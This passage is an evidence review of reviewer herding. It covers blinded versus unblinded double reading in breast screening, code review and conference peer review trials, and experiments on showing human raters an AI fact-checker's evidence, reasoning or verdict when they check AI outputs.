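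When a second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, a centre that arbitrates only disagreements sends her straight to the assessment clinic. Out of 1,000 first-reader recalls, second readers disagree with 386 when reading blind and 330 when they can see the first decision. Visible reading therefore sends 56 more women to the clinic without arbitration, the step meant to catch false alarms. Cooper and colleagues offer this as the reason blinded centres recalled fewer women and a higher proportion of those recalled had cancer (the *positive predictive value*).

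Blinding adds only two disagreements per 1,000 women for arbitrators to settle, whereas it nearly doubled their load in the earlier example of five reviewers. Most mammograms are clearly normal, so two independent readers seldom disagree.

In the model, a 60-year-old woman's odds of recall after arbitration were 0.923 times as high with a blinded second reader at her first screen (95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986) and 0.871 times as high at later screens (0.829 to 0.915). The odds ratio for cancer detection was 1.029 (0.970 to 1.089), so blinding may have had no effect on detection. The effect was still unclear when cancers found within three years of a clear screen were counted, as screening had caught 82.4% of cancers with blinding and 82.6% without.

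### How much of the difference is due to blinding

Fourteen centres used blind reading, 23 did not and six had a mixture. Blinding was not assigned at random, so centres that choose it may differ in other ways, such as having more experienced staff.

The first row of the table shows that first readers recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), although a first reader has no earlier opinion to copy. That rate is about 5% lower, and recalls after arbitration also fell by about 5%, so the raw drop in recalls could have come from stricter first readers alone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their opinion, or that independent reading may train people, but they accept that the centres may simply differ. In the six mixed centres, with 179,573 women, the odds of recall were 0.883 times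 as high with blinding, close to the overall result. This is only a partial check, because readers in those centres chose when to use the blind mode rather than being assigned to it.

Seeing the first opinion probably caused the gap of five percentage points in agreement, which is evidence of copying. Stricter first readers are an unlikely explanation for the gap, because they should recall the more obvious cases and second readers should agree with those more often, yet blinded second readers agreed less. A general reluctance to recall does not explain it either, because blinded second readers recalled just as many of the women whom the first reader had passed. The gain of 1.5 points in positive predictive value is much less certain.

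It is also unclear how second readers used the first opinion, since the records contain only decisions. Some may have deferred to it. Others may have looked harder because a colleague had found something, and come to see it too. Either would explain why they copied recalls but not clear results, because a recall is unusual and suggests that there is something to find, while readers expect "no recall" for 19 women in 20.

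### When one recall is enough

In the southern Netherlands the same change had a different result, because the programme had no arbitration. If either reader wanted a recall, the woman went to hospital. Between 2009 and 2011 the programme alternated monthly between blinded and non-blinded reading, which makes the two groups easier to compare than the English ones. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) covered 44,491 screens read one way and 42,996 read the other.

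Blinded reading raised the programme's *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches, from 76% to 83%. Cooper and colleagues, who summarise the Dutch results, also report that cancers appearing between screens fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women. But false alarms increased. Weber and colleagues report that benign ultrasound-guided needle biopsies rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens, and benign X-ray-guided ones rose from 4.7 to 5.9.

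The Dutch team then had a third radiologist go back over the disagreements and decide each one, as an English arbiter would. Set beside the programme's real results, the projected ones show how much depends on the rule for disagreements:

| If the readers disagree | Second reader | Women recalled | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the woman (actual) | Blinded | 3.3% | 83% |
| Recall the woman (actual) | Not blinded | 2.9% | 76% |
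| A third reader decides (projected) | Blinded | 2.2% | 76% |
| A third reader decides (projected) | Not blinded | 2.3% | 73% |

Blinding leads to more recalls and more cancers found when there is no arbitration. When a third reader arbitrates, blinding hardly changes the number of recalls, but more of them are justified, with a projected positive predictive value of 31.2% with blinding and 27.5% without. Arbitration also removes more than half of the gain in sensitivity. Nobody tested the difference between the two sets of projections statistically, and radiologists rereading old cases know that no patient depends on their answers. Still, the pattern fits the English one, where blinding was associated with fewer recalls and no clear change in the number of cancers found.

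The Dutch and English results also seem to conflict. Among the Dutch readers, a single recall was enough, so a second reader could change the outcome only for women the first reader had passed. The extra Dutch recalls must therefore have come from second readers who disagreed with a clear result, unless first readers also recalled more. This suggests that Dutch readers who could see "no recall" tended to go along with it, whereas English readers did not. One possible reason is that an English reader who questions a clear result sends the woman to an arbiter, while a Dutch reader sent her to hospital on that opinion alone. Decisions made after a clear result are the more relevant ones for judging whether reviewers copy earlier approvals, and the evidence on them is unsettled.

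A later Dutch series gives an idea of how much an independent second reader adds. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covered 99,013 blinded double readings. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. Only 13% of these additional recalls found cancer, against 21% of the first readers' recalls, as expected for cases a trained colleague had already passed. The invasive cancers they added were also more often of the lowest grade (59% against 40%), and some of those might never have harmed the woman. The blinding was only partial, since both radiologists could see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman.

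The readers disagreed about every one of those 82 cancers, so an arbiter could have dismissed any of them. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader at screening mammography*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues examined a compromise in which a third reader decides only the disagreements about low-suspicion findings, and in all other disagreements the woman is recalled. In their series of 84,927 screens, this would have lowered the recall rate without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity.

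### Whose opinion comes first

Second readers don't give every first opinion the same weight. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 cases from the north-east of Scotland, where the second reader is initially blinded to the first reader's opinion but can choose to see it. The more the first reader's experience exceeded the second's, the more the pair agreed. The records don't show which second readers looked at the first opinion. However, reading order made a difference for four of the ten readers the researchers could test, which shouldn't happen if both members of a pair read blind.

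Agreement had no measurable link with cancers found or women recalled, which de Vries and colleagues take as a sign that deference did no harm. The data could hardly have shown harm, though, because the 81 pairs of readers averaged only about nine cancers each (712 in total). De Vries and colleagues also suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers, to learn. The English software has a neater arrangement for trainees. It accepts their opinions but leaves them out of the result, so a trainee who copies an expert isn't counted as a second independent reader.

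### Software as one of the readers

An AI second reader that never receives the first reader's opinion cannot copy it, so using one is an extreme form of blinding, and this affects arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from two London centres, paired the first reader's original decision with the verdict of a Google system, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the other, which arbitrated every recall. Total reading time would still have fallen by an estimated 36% and 44%, because the time saved on second readings exceeded the time added by arbitration.

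The final results were about as good as those of two human readers, but arbitration largely removed the software's most interesting contribution, which was flagging cancers that screening would otherwise find only at the next round, three years later. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 34% of these cancers, compared with 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.1% and 5.5%. Arbiters correctly overruled the software on 2,307 women without cancer, and wrongly on 93 women who had it or later developed it. The arbiters weren't always to blame for the wrong decisions, because the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known.

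Arbiters are reviewers too, and they usually see the earlier verdicts. AuntMinnie's news report *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* breaks down the consensus panels' decisions in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD by who had flagged the case. Panels recalled 14.2% of women flagged by a single radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by the software alone. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* shows the same pattern for women flagged twice. When two radiologists but not the software had flagged a woman, panels recalled her 57.2% of the time, and 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. When one radiologist and the software had flagged her, the figures were 38.6% and 25%. So about 14 in 1,000 cases flagged by two radiologists led to a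 cancer diagnosis, compared with 97 in 1,000 flagged by a radiologist and the software. Panels gave more weight to agreement between two radiologists than to agreement between a radiologist and the software, perhaps without allowing for the chance that the same harmless feature had misled both radiologists. The follow-up had not finished, so the number of cancers the panels dismissed in each group was still unknown.

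Two other recent trials withheld the software's opinion until the human readers had finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scottish GEMINI study, in which software read the images of 10,889 women and flagged 1,345 whom double reading had not recalled. Arbiters looked at each of these again, in most cases for half a minute or less, and recalled 55. Eleven of them had cancer, in addition to the 106 women whose cancers routine reading had found. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German trial that added software as a third reader for 15,356 women and showed radiologists its result only at the consensus meeting. The software raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115, but it also added 861 cases to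 the meeting and led to 149 more recalls. Both trials compare three opinions with two, so they show what another independent reader adds but not whether hiding its opinion helps.

Simulations of double reading that reuse past decisions can include the copying they are meant to avoid. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* paired software with the past decisions of first readers. Where the two disagreed and no arbiter had seen the case, the simulation used the original second reader's opinion as the arbiter's. That second reader had been free to look at the first reader's opinion, so the verdict used for arbitration could have been copied from it.

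When the second reader does see the first opinion, its source affects how often they correct its errors. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the marks that a first reader had made on the images of 220 women. The study randomised whether the first reader was a colleague or an AI system, and whether the radiologists were told which. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI system. Telling them the source raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. The radiologists always saw the marks, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without them.

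### What a split verdict sets off

How the screening results apply to a developer with two reviewers per AI output depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. If one rejection is enough to block the output, as one reader's decision to recall was enough in the Netherlands, hiding the first verdict should catch more bad outputs but also block more good ones. If a third person settles disagreements, as in England, hiding the first verdict should mainly reduce needless rejections, provided that person can tell a false alarm from a real fault.

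Under a third rule, which neither programme used, an output is blocked only if both reviewers reject it. A developer who keeps this rule when adopting blind review may end up with a weaker filter. At the English rates, blinding would reduce the share of first rejections that the second reviewer confirms from 67% to 61%, and some of the additional outputs that got through would be faulty.

Blinding adds little burden in England because readers agree about more than 96% of women. It will add more in some other settings, since two people judging whether a chatbot's reply is tactful, for example, may disagree far more often. Mammography readers are also unusually practised. In England they must read at least 5,000 cases a year, and they can compare their decisions with what the clinic later found. Reviewers of AI outputs often get no such feedback, which might make them rely on a visible verdict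 more than radiologists do.

A developer could find out by copying the Dutch design. This would mean hiding the first verdict in alternate months, recording whether each reviewer saw it, and checking a sample of outputs against gold answers. The sample would need to include approvals as well as rejections, because a faulty output that two reviewers have approved may never be noticed, whereas a cancer that both readers miss usually becomes apparent within a few years.

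## Code review and conference peer review, where trials found little herding

In English breast screening, second readers who could see the first decision copied some of the recalls. Most software teams nevertheless let reviewers see one another's comments during *code review*, when developers check a colleague's change to a program before it goes into use. The common tools show these comments immediately. At many scientific conferences, reviewers first write their reviews alone, then read one another's and discuss the paper. Randomised experiments in both settings have found little harm from letting reviewers see others' opinions. How reassuring that is depends on what the reviewers saw and how large an effect each experiment could have missed.

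### A comment that points to a bug

*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a comment about one kind of bug makes later reviewers look for more of that kind and overlook others. In the experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two short Java programs. Nearly three-quarters of them had at least three years of professional experience. Each program contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment from a supposed earlier reviewer that correctly pointed out one of the two bugs of the same kind, and the rest saw no comment.

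In the first program, the comment was about an input that might be missing, which would crash the program. Reviewers seldom check for this because they expect whoever calls the code to supply a proper value. In the second program, the comment was about a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for. The table shows how many developers found each of the remaining bugs.

| Remaining bug | Comment shown | No comment | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
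|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1: same kind as in the comment (missing input) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 12.2 (2.2 to 67.9) |
| Program 1: other kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.43 (0.09 to 2.00) |
| Program 2: same kind as in the comment (wrong result) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 1.77 (0.54 to 5.81) |
| Program 2: other kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.81 (0.25 to 2.64) |

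The comment about missing inputs made developers about five times as likely to find the second bug of that kind. None of the other differences was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of things they would otherwise forget, and that their data give no reason to hide the comments.

There is strong evidence that comments help with unusual bugs, although the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The evidence that they do no harm is much weaker. In both programs, developers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug slightly less often. In total, 27 of 43 developers (63%) found it with a comment, compared with 30 of 42 (71%) without one. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 29 percentage points worse to 11 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point drop.

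Spadini and colleagues accept that they may have had too few participants, but argue that even with ten times as many, the same rates would amount to a trivial effect. They assume that the observed rates are the true ones, which a sample of this size can't establish. A fall from 82% to 67%, as in the first program, would also matter to a team that relies on review to catch bugs.

### Why "approved" is different

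A comment like the one in this experiment gives the next reviewer evidence as well as a conclusion. The reviewer can look at the line to see whether the input could be missing, and can usually spot a mistaken comment within a minute. In the cascade model, this is like seeing the reading behind an earlier verdict.

A bare "approved" doesn't point to anything specific, so a second reviewer can check it only by repeating the whole review, which is the work they are tempted to skip when they see an approval. Participants in the experiment saw no approvals, and the comments were always correct, so they had no mistaken verdict to follow.

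A reviewer can also read a comment as approval of everything it leaves out. If a colleague has marked only line 12, the reviewer may assume the other lines are fine. Some participants who missed the second wrong-result bug said they had concentrated on the first.

Some evidence about bare votes comes from working projects. Spadini and colleagues describe a study by Thongtanunam and Hassan of tens of thousands of code changes in two open-source projects, where reviewers could see earlier votes. The share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier ones was associated with how prone to defects the change was, though other factors mattered more. Earlier votes may have influenced later ones, but reviewers could also agree more or less often depending on the quality of the code, without any copying.

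### When the earlier review comes from an AI

Reviewers seem more likely to neglect the unmarked lines when the earlier review looks complete. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with seeded faults. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a ChatGPT review, which they could edit. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the seeded faults on average, but the developers' edited versions identified a median of only 50%, the same as the reviews they wrote from scratch.

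If the developers had searched as thoroughly as they did alone, and had missed faults independently of ChatGPT, the combined reviews would have contained about 71% of the faults. This benchmark is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and because a fault that is hard for a model to find may be hard for a person too. But the 24 reviews that started from ChatGPT also covered fewer different lines in total (371) than the 24 written from scratch (484).

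When all members of a panel start from the same AI review, this loss of variety makes them more likely to share errors. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automatic review only after they have submitted their own. They found that ChatGPT's review made no difference to the number of seeded faults found, but this result is imprecise. The odds ratio was almost exactly 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2.

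Keeping an AI comment in an experiment takes no effort, and developers are more selective when they have to change their code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. Visible AI output can also make reviewers do more work. In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers who saw AI-written patches spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the patches by default. The trial didn't measure missed bugs, but it doesn't suggest that reviewers accepted the patches without checking them.

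### AI-written code and earlier approvals

None of these experiments tested what happens when a reviewer of AI-written code sees that someone has already approved it. People who review such code often share the work with AI agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 5,350 AI-written *pull requests* (proposed code changes) that at least one person reviewed, and AI agents also took part in reviewing 4,034 (75%) of them.

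Experimenters have mostly varied things other than whether reviewers see earlier verdicts. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) compares earlier research, including an experiment in which 385 developers judged code revisions labelled as the work of a person or an AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists controlled studies of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, among the research still needed on reviewing AI-written code.

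*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reused the two programs from Spadini and colleagues' experiment, along with two others, and told reviewers the code author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The author's rank biased the reviewers' ratings, but the AI label did not. If reviewers give weight to a senior author's name, they may well do the same for a senior colleague's approval.

Approval logs provide weaker evidence than an experiment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, while approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but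 they did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved.

If two such reviewers judged every change independently, without seeing each other's verdicts, the chance that both approved would still rise from 9% to 14% over the period. An observer who saw only the growing number of double approvals could mistake them for herding. Workload may add to the drift. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) estimates that after an open-source project adopts an AI reviewer, its maintainers review 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

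AI judges could also influence one another. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI reviewers that saw another reviewer's list of findings with AI reviewers that did not, and detected no effect on how many planted defects they caught. The comparison used only eight cases, and at least six would have had to differ, all in the same direction, for the result to be significant, so Kwon does not conclude that showing and hiding the list are equivalent.

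### Commit first, then reveal

A developer could copy the conferences' compromise, in which reviewers commit to a judgement before seeing the others' and may then revise it. At ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, three or four people reviewed each paper and scored it from 1 to 6. After the authors replied, the reviewers read one another's reviews and discussed the paper online. An *area chair*, similar to a journal editor, oversaw the discussion and helped make the final decision.

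Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the person who opened the discussion swayed the decision on a paper. They selected 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed and divided them at random. For 755 papers they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for 789 they asked the harshest. These reviewers could start two days before the others were told it was open. The organisers then asked the reviewer at the other extreme to contribute, so that both kinds of reviewer would take part in each group and only the order would differ. They didn't tell the reviewers or area chairs about the experiment.

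Some reviewers ignored the request, but enough complied to change who spoke first. The most favourable reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of papers in the first group and 9% in the second. The harshest reviewer opened it for 15% in the first group and 59% in the second.

| | Most favourable reviewer asked to open | Harshest reviewer asked to open | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
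| Opener's average first score | 4.03 | 2.76 | 1.27 (1.15 to 1.39) |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% | −4 points (−8 to 1) |
| Change in opener's score | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.30 (−0.37 to −0.23) |
| Change in average score, all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Change in standard deviation of scores | −0.23 | −0.21 | −0.02 (−0.05 to 0.02) |

If reviewers had followed the opener, the conference would have accepted more papers in the first group. It accepted slightly fewer, though the difference could be due to chance. This null result is far more informative than the one from code review, because the interval extends only to an advantage of about one percentage point. The request switched the opener from the harshest reviewer to the most favourable for about 44% of papers, so actually switching the opener could have a slightly larger effect, perhaps two or three points. An effect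 in the opposite direction remains possible. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that a harsh opener who softens might set a conciliatory tone, though they found no significant evidence of it.

Earlier laboratory research found that the first proposal in a group discussion predicts the outcome well. In much of that research the first speaker volunteered, and people who volunteer may also be good at winning arguments. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that an experiment that picked the first speaker at random found a much smaller influence. Anonymity may also have limited herding at ICML. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) explain in the journal version of the paper that reviewers couldn't see one another's names during the discussion, so they couldn't defer to a famous colleague.

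The trial compared two orders of speaking. It didn't test the effect of seeing the other reviews, because reviewers in both groups could read them all before the discussion began. Reviewers did influence one another. Those who opened the discussion moved towards the average, and the standard deviation of a paper's scores fell from 1.1 to 0.9, whoever had been asked to open. The average score hardly changed.

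Reviewers can agree more without judging better. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers discussed the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within pairs but not between different pairs, so each pair had apparently settled on a shared answer without becoming more accurate.

A developer who uses this design should therefore keep the first verdicts. Suppose three reviewers, each right 70% of the time, judge a draft alone and then all adopt the majority view. Every final vote is 3–0 and is right 78% of the time. The first verdicts are unanimous on 37% of drafts, and right 93% of the time on those. They are split on the other 63%, where the majority is right only 70% of the time. If the developer keeps only the final votes, they can't tell which drafts split the reviewers and most need arbitration.

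### Clinging to a first score

Reviewers who commit to a score before seeing anyone else's may anchor to their own verdict instead, and stick to it when better evidence arrives. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, looked for this effect among 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, who each reviewed the same invented paper during a video call.

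Half of the reviewers saw an animated chart of the paper's main result, which showed a large improvement. The other half saw the chart frozen on a frame where the improvement was tiny. After this second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. Blaming a technical fault gave reviewers no reason to mark the paper down for the authors' carelessness. Without anchoring, their revised scores should have matched those of the reviewers who saw the working chart from the start.

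The reviewers' average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, close to the other group's 6.04. Their average score for the paper's evidence rose from 1.91 to 2.39 out of 4, slightly above the other group's 2.35. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring.

The trial was too small to reliably detect whether reviewers stuck to their initial overall scores. Liu and colleagues estimated beforehand that 100 participants would be enough to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they expected. With that much variation, the standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 points. The frozen chart had lowered the overall score by only 0.5 points, so even if nobody had revised that score, the trial would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the difference.

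The evidence score is a better test because the frozen chart affected it more clearly. Before the revisions, a randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group had a 64% chance of having given a higher score than one from the frozen-chart group, counting ties as half. After the revisions, the chance was 49%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 59%. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have kept entirely to their first scores, but more than half of the original difference could have remained. Reviewers who were unsure of their judgement may be more prone to anchoring. Among them, revised overall scores averaged 5.62 in the frozen-chart group and 6.15 in the working-chart group, but each group had only 13 such reviewers.

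The participants could also change their minds without embarrassment, because a technical fault had misled them and no colleague was watching. A reviewer who has rejected an output and then learns that two colleagues approved it has to admit a mistake to switch, so they may be more stubborn.

On the other hand, reviewers may give way too easily. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores that the experimenters had invented and attributed to other reviewers. They had already committed to their own scores, but still moved towards invented ones that contained no information about the work. Whether reviewers are too stubborn or give way too easily, only their revised verdicts are affected. Their first verdicts are already on record, and a developer can still count them as independent.

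## Showing human raters an AI's verdict, its reasons or only its evidence

In code review and peer review, the earlier opinion usually comes from a colleague. People who check AI outputs often see a model's opinion instead, because a developer can run an AI judge on every output at little cost. The developer can also choose whether to show them the judge's verdict, the reasoning behind it, or only the sources it found.

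### Marks from a colleague or a machine

Few researchers have tested what happens when people who judge AI outputs see other people's judgements. The closest experiment comes from machine translation. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had 18 professional translators mark the errors in news translations, nearly all produced by machines. The translators then received translations with errors already marked, and could keep, change or delete these marks and add new ones. The existing marks came from the translator's own first attempt, another translator or an AI system, and the translators didn't know which. The ranges in the table cover two language pairs.

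| Source of the earlier marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added, relative to the earlier number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator's own first attempt | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| AI system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

The translators changed or deleted at least a third of a colleague's marks, and they kept looking for errors the colleague had missed. They added the most marks when they started from an AI system's, largely because those systems had marked far fewer errors than people do. By rough arithmetic, translators who started from AI marks ended with about as many marks as translators who started from nothing. When the AI system marks too much, raters can end with many more. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters who started from a long list of AI marks ended with three times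 as many as raters who had no list.

Riley and colleagues planted false error marks to test whether translators would accept them blindly. They labelled one or two random words as major errors, in places where none of three translators had found a fault. On average, translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. The medians were lower, at 9% and 13.5%, because a few translators accepted far more than the rest, including one who kept 79%. A developer who looked only at the average would not notice that one reviewer was adding almost nothing.

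Seeing earlier marks also seems to have improved the translators' judgement. Two people who start from the same marks will agree more whether or not the marks are right, so Riley and colleagues compared translators who had not seen each other's work. When both had revised earlier marks, their agreement on which of two translations was better rose from about 53% to 57% for Chinese into English and from 57% to 65% for English into German. Part of the gain came from translators who had only revised their own marks, so a second look helps even without a colleague.

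An error mark, like a code-review comment, gives the next person something more specific to check than a bare "approve". Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people reviewing AI outputs see colleagues' bare approvals, which is the case closest to the line of reviewers in the standard cascade model.

In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw second opinions from their peers alongside an AI's advice followed the AI less. They accepted fewer of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct advice, even when the peers mostly agreed with the AI.

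### One fact-check, ten displays

The most detailed comparison of displays comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

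The team also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of all the sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average crowdworker. But it was right about only 60.5% of the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower. People did better on these, so a sensible developer would send those sentences to people and let the AI decide the rest. To find out what those people should see, Jain and colleagues tested nine displays and a condition with no AI help, assigning about 72 crowdworkers to each and nobody to more than one.

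A display can help raters on some sentences and mislead them on others, and overall accuracy does not separate the two effects. The team therefore split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. *Over-reliance* means that raters do worse with the display than without it on sentences where the AI was wrong. Counting the mistakes that raters share with the AI would exaggerate over-reliance, because the AI tends to fail on sentences that people also find hard. Even unaided raters did about ten percentage points worse on the sentences the AI got wrong.

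| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unaided raters overall, but the appendix gives 67.3%, and only 67.3% fits the breakdown. The 45% is calculated from the other numbers in its row.

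Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict, with or without its confidence score, and when they saw only the verdict and the confidence score. On sentences the AI got wrong, showing a verdict on its own, or reasoning without a verdict, did not significantly lower raters' accuracy. These displays may still do some harm, since their estimated effects were all negative and at least one narrowly missed significance.

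Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A likely reason is that the AI can find a relevant page and then misread it. Raters who see only the quotation can still read it correctly, without being exposed to the misreading in the AI's reasoning. Search results without the selected quotations made no difference, so much of the benefit apparently came from the selection.

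Another display showed one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. It caused no over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the AI was right. Raters may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display.

The results for showing evidence alone are promising but not conclusive. It was the only one of the nine displays that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and with nine comparisons, a result that strong would occur by chance fairly often. It was significantly better than only two of the other displays. The finding that it did no harm when the AI was wrong is also imprecise, because the AI was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences. A rough 95% interval runs from about six points worse than unaided raters to ten points better.

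### Better raters, worse panels

The bottom row of the table matters more for a panel than for a single rater. The display with the verdict raised the average rater's accuracy from 67.3% to 69.8%, but it did so by making raters follow the AI more closely, so they made mistakes on the same sentences.

If five people rated each sentence without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would be right about 80% of the time without AI help, 86% with the AI's evidence, and 75% with its evidence, reasoning and verdict. These estimates assume that all the sentences in a column of the table are equally hard, and that raters who see the same display make their mistakes independently on each sentence. Showing all three makes the panel less accurate than it would be without AI help, even though each rater is slightly more accurate. On the sentences the AI got wrong, each rater who sees all three is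 right 45% of the time, and the majority is right 41% of the time. Without AI help, taking a majority raises accuracy on those sentences from 61.5% to 71%.

Real sentences vary in difficulty, so actual majorities will differ from these figures. In a follow-up experiment, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the evidence display. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, and their majority verdicts 84.5% of the time. Using those majority verdicts for the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdicts for the others gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters and 87.7% with the AI alone.

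Some of that improvement may have come from experience, because people who had taken part before could join the follow-up. A later round with the same pool suggests that it did. Unaided raters scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences, slightly more than the evidence group had scored in the ten-way comparison, and the evidence display no longer gave a significant benefit. The fullest display, which showed evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0%.

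Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, though weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. The AI fact-checker had not changed, but its verdicts on these sentences were now much less reliable than the raters' own. Whatever the cause, a developer can't test a display once on beginners and assume it will suit the same team months later.

### Explanations that hide mistakes

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found that people are more alert to mistakes when they see evidence without a conclusion. In the study, 162 people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation from what the instructions called "a different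 AI".

| What people could see | Accepted the answer | Right overall | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | about 9% | 46 |
| Three passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | about 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | about 2% | 25 |

The columns on wrong and right answers are calculated from the first two. People shown the explanation missed most of the wrong answers but almost never rejected a right one, so the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. A developer who uses reviewers to catch faults would prefer to show them the passages, even though people were faster with the explanation and just as confident.

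The explanation was more one-sided than an honest second opinion because the researchers had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. People therefore mostly read arguments for that answer while believing they were reading an independent check. An AI judge free to disagree would presumably have misled them less often.

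People who could open the full article tended to do best on answers that summarised or listed several points, perhaps because the three passages left out something raters needed. Evidence that a model selects can mislead by omission, and a reviewer who sees only that evidence has no way to notice what was left out.

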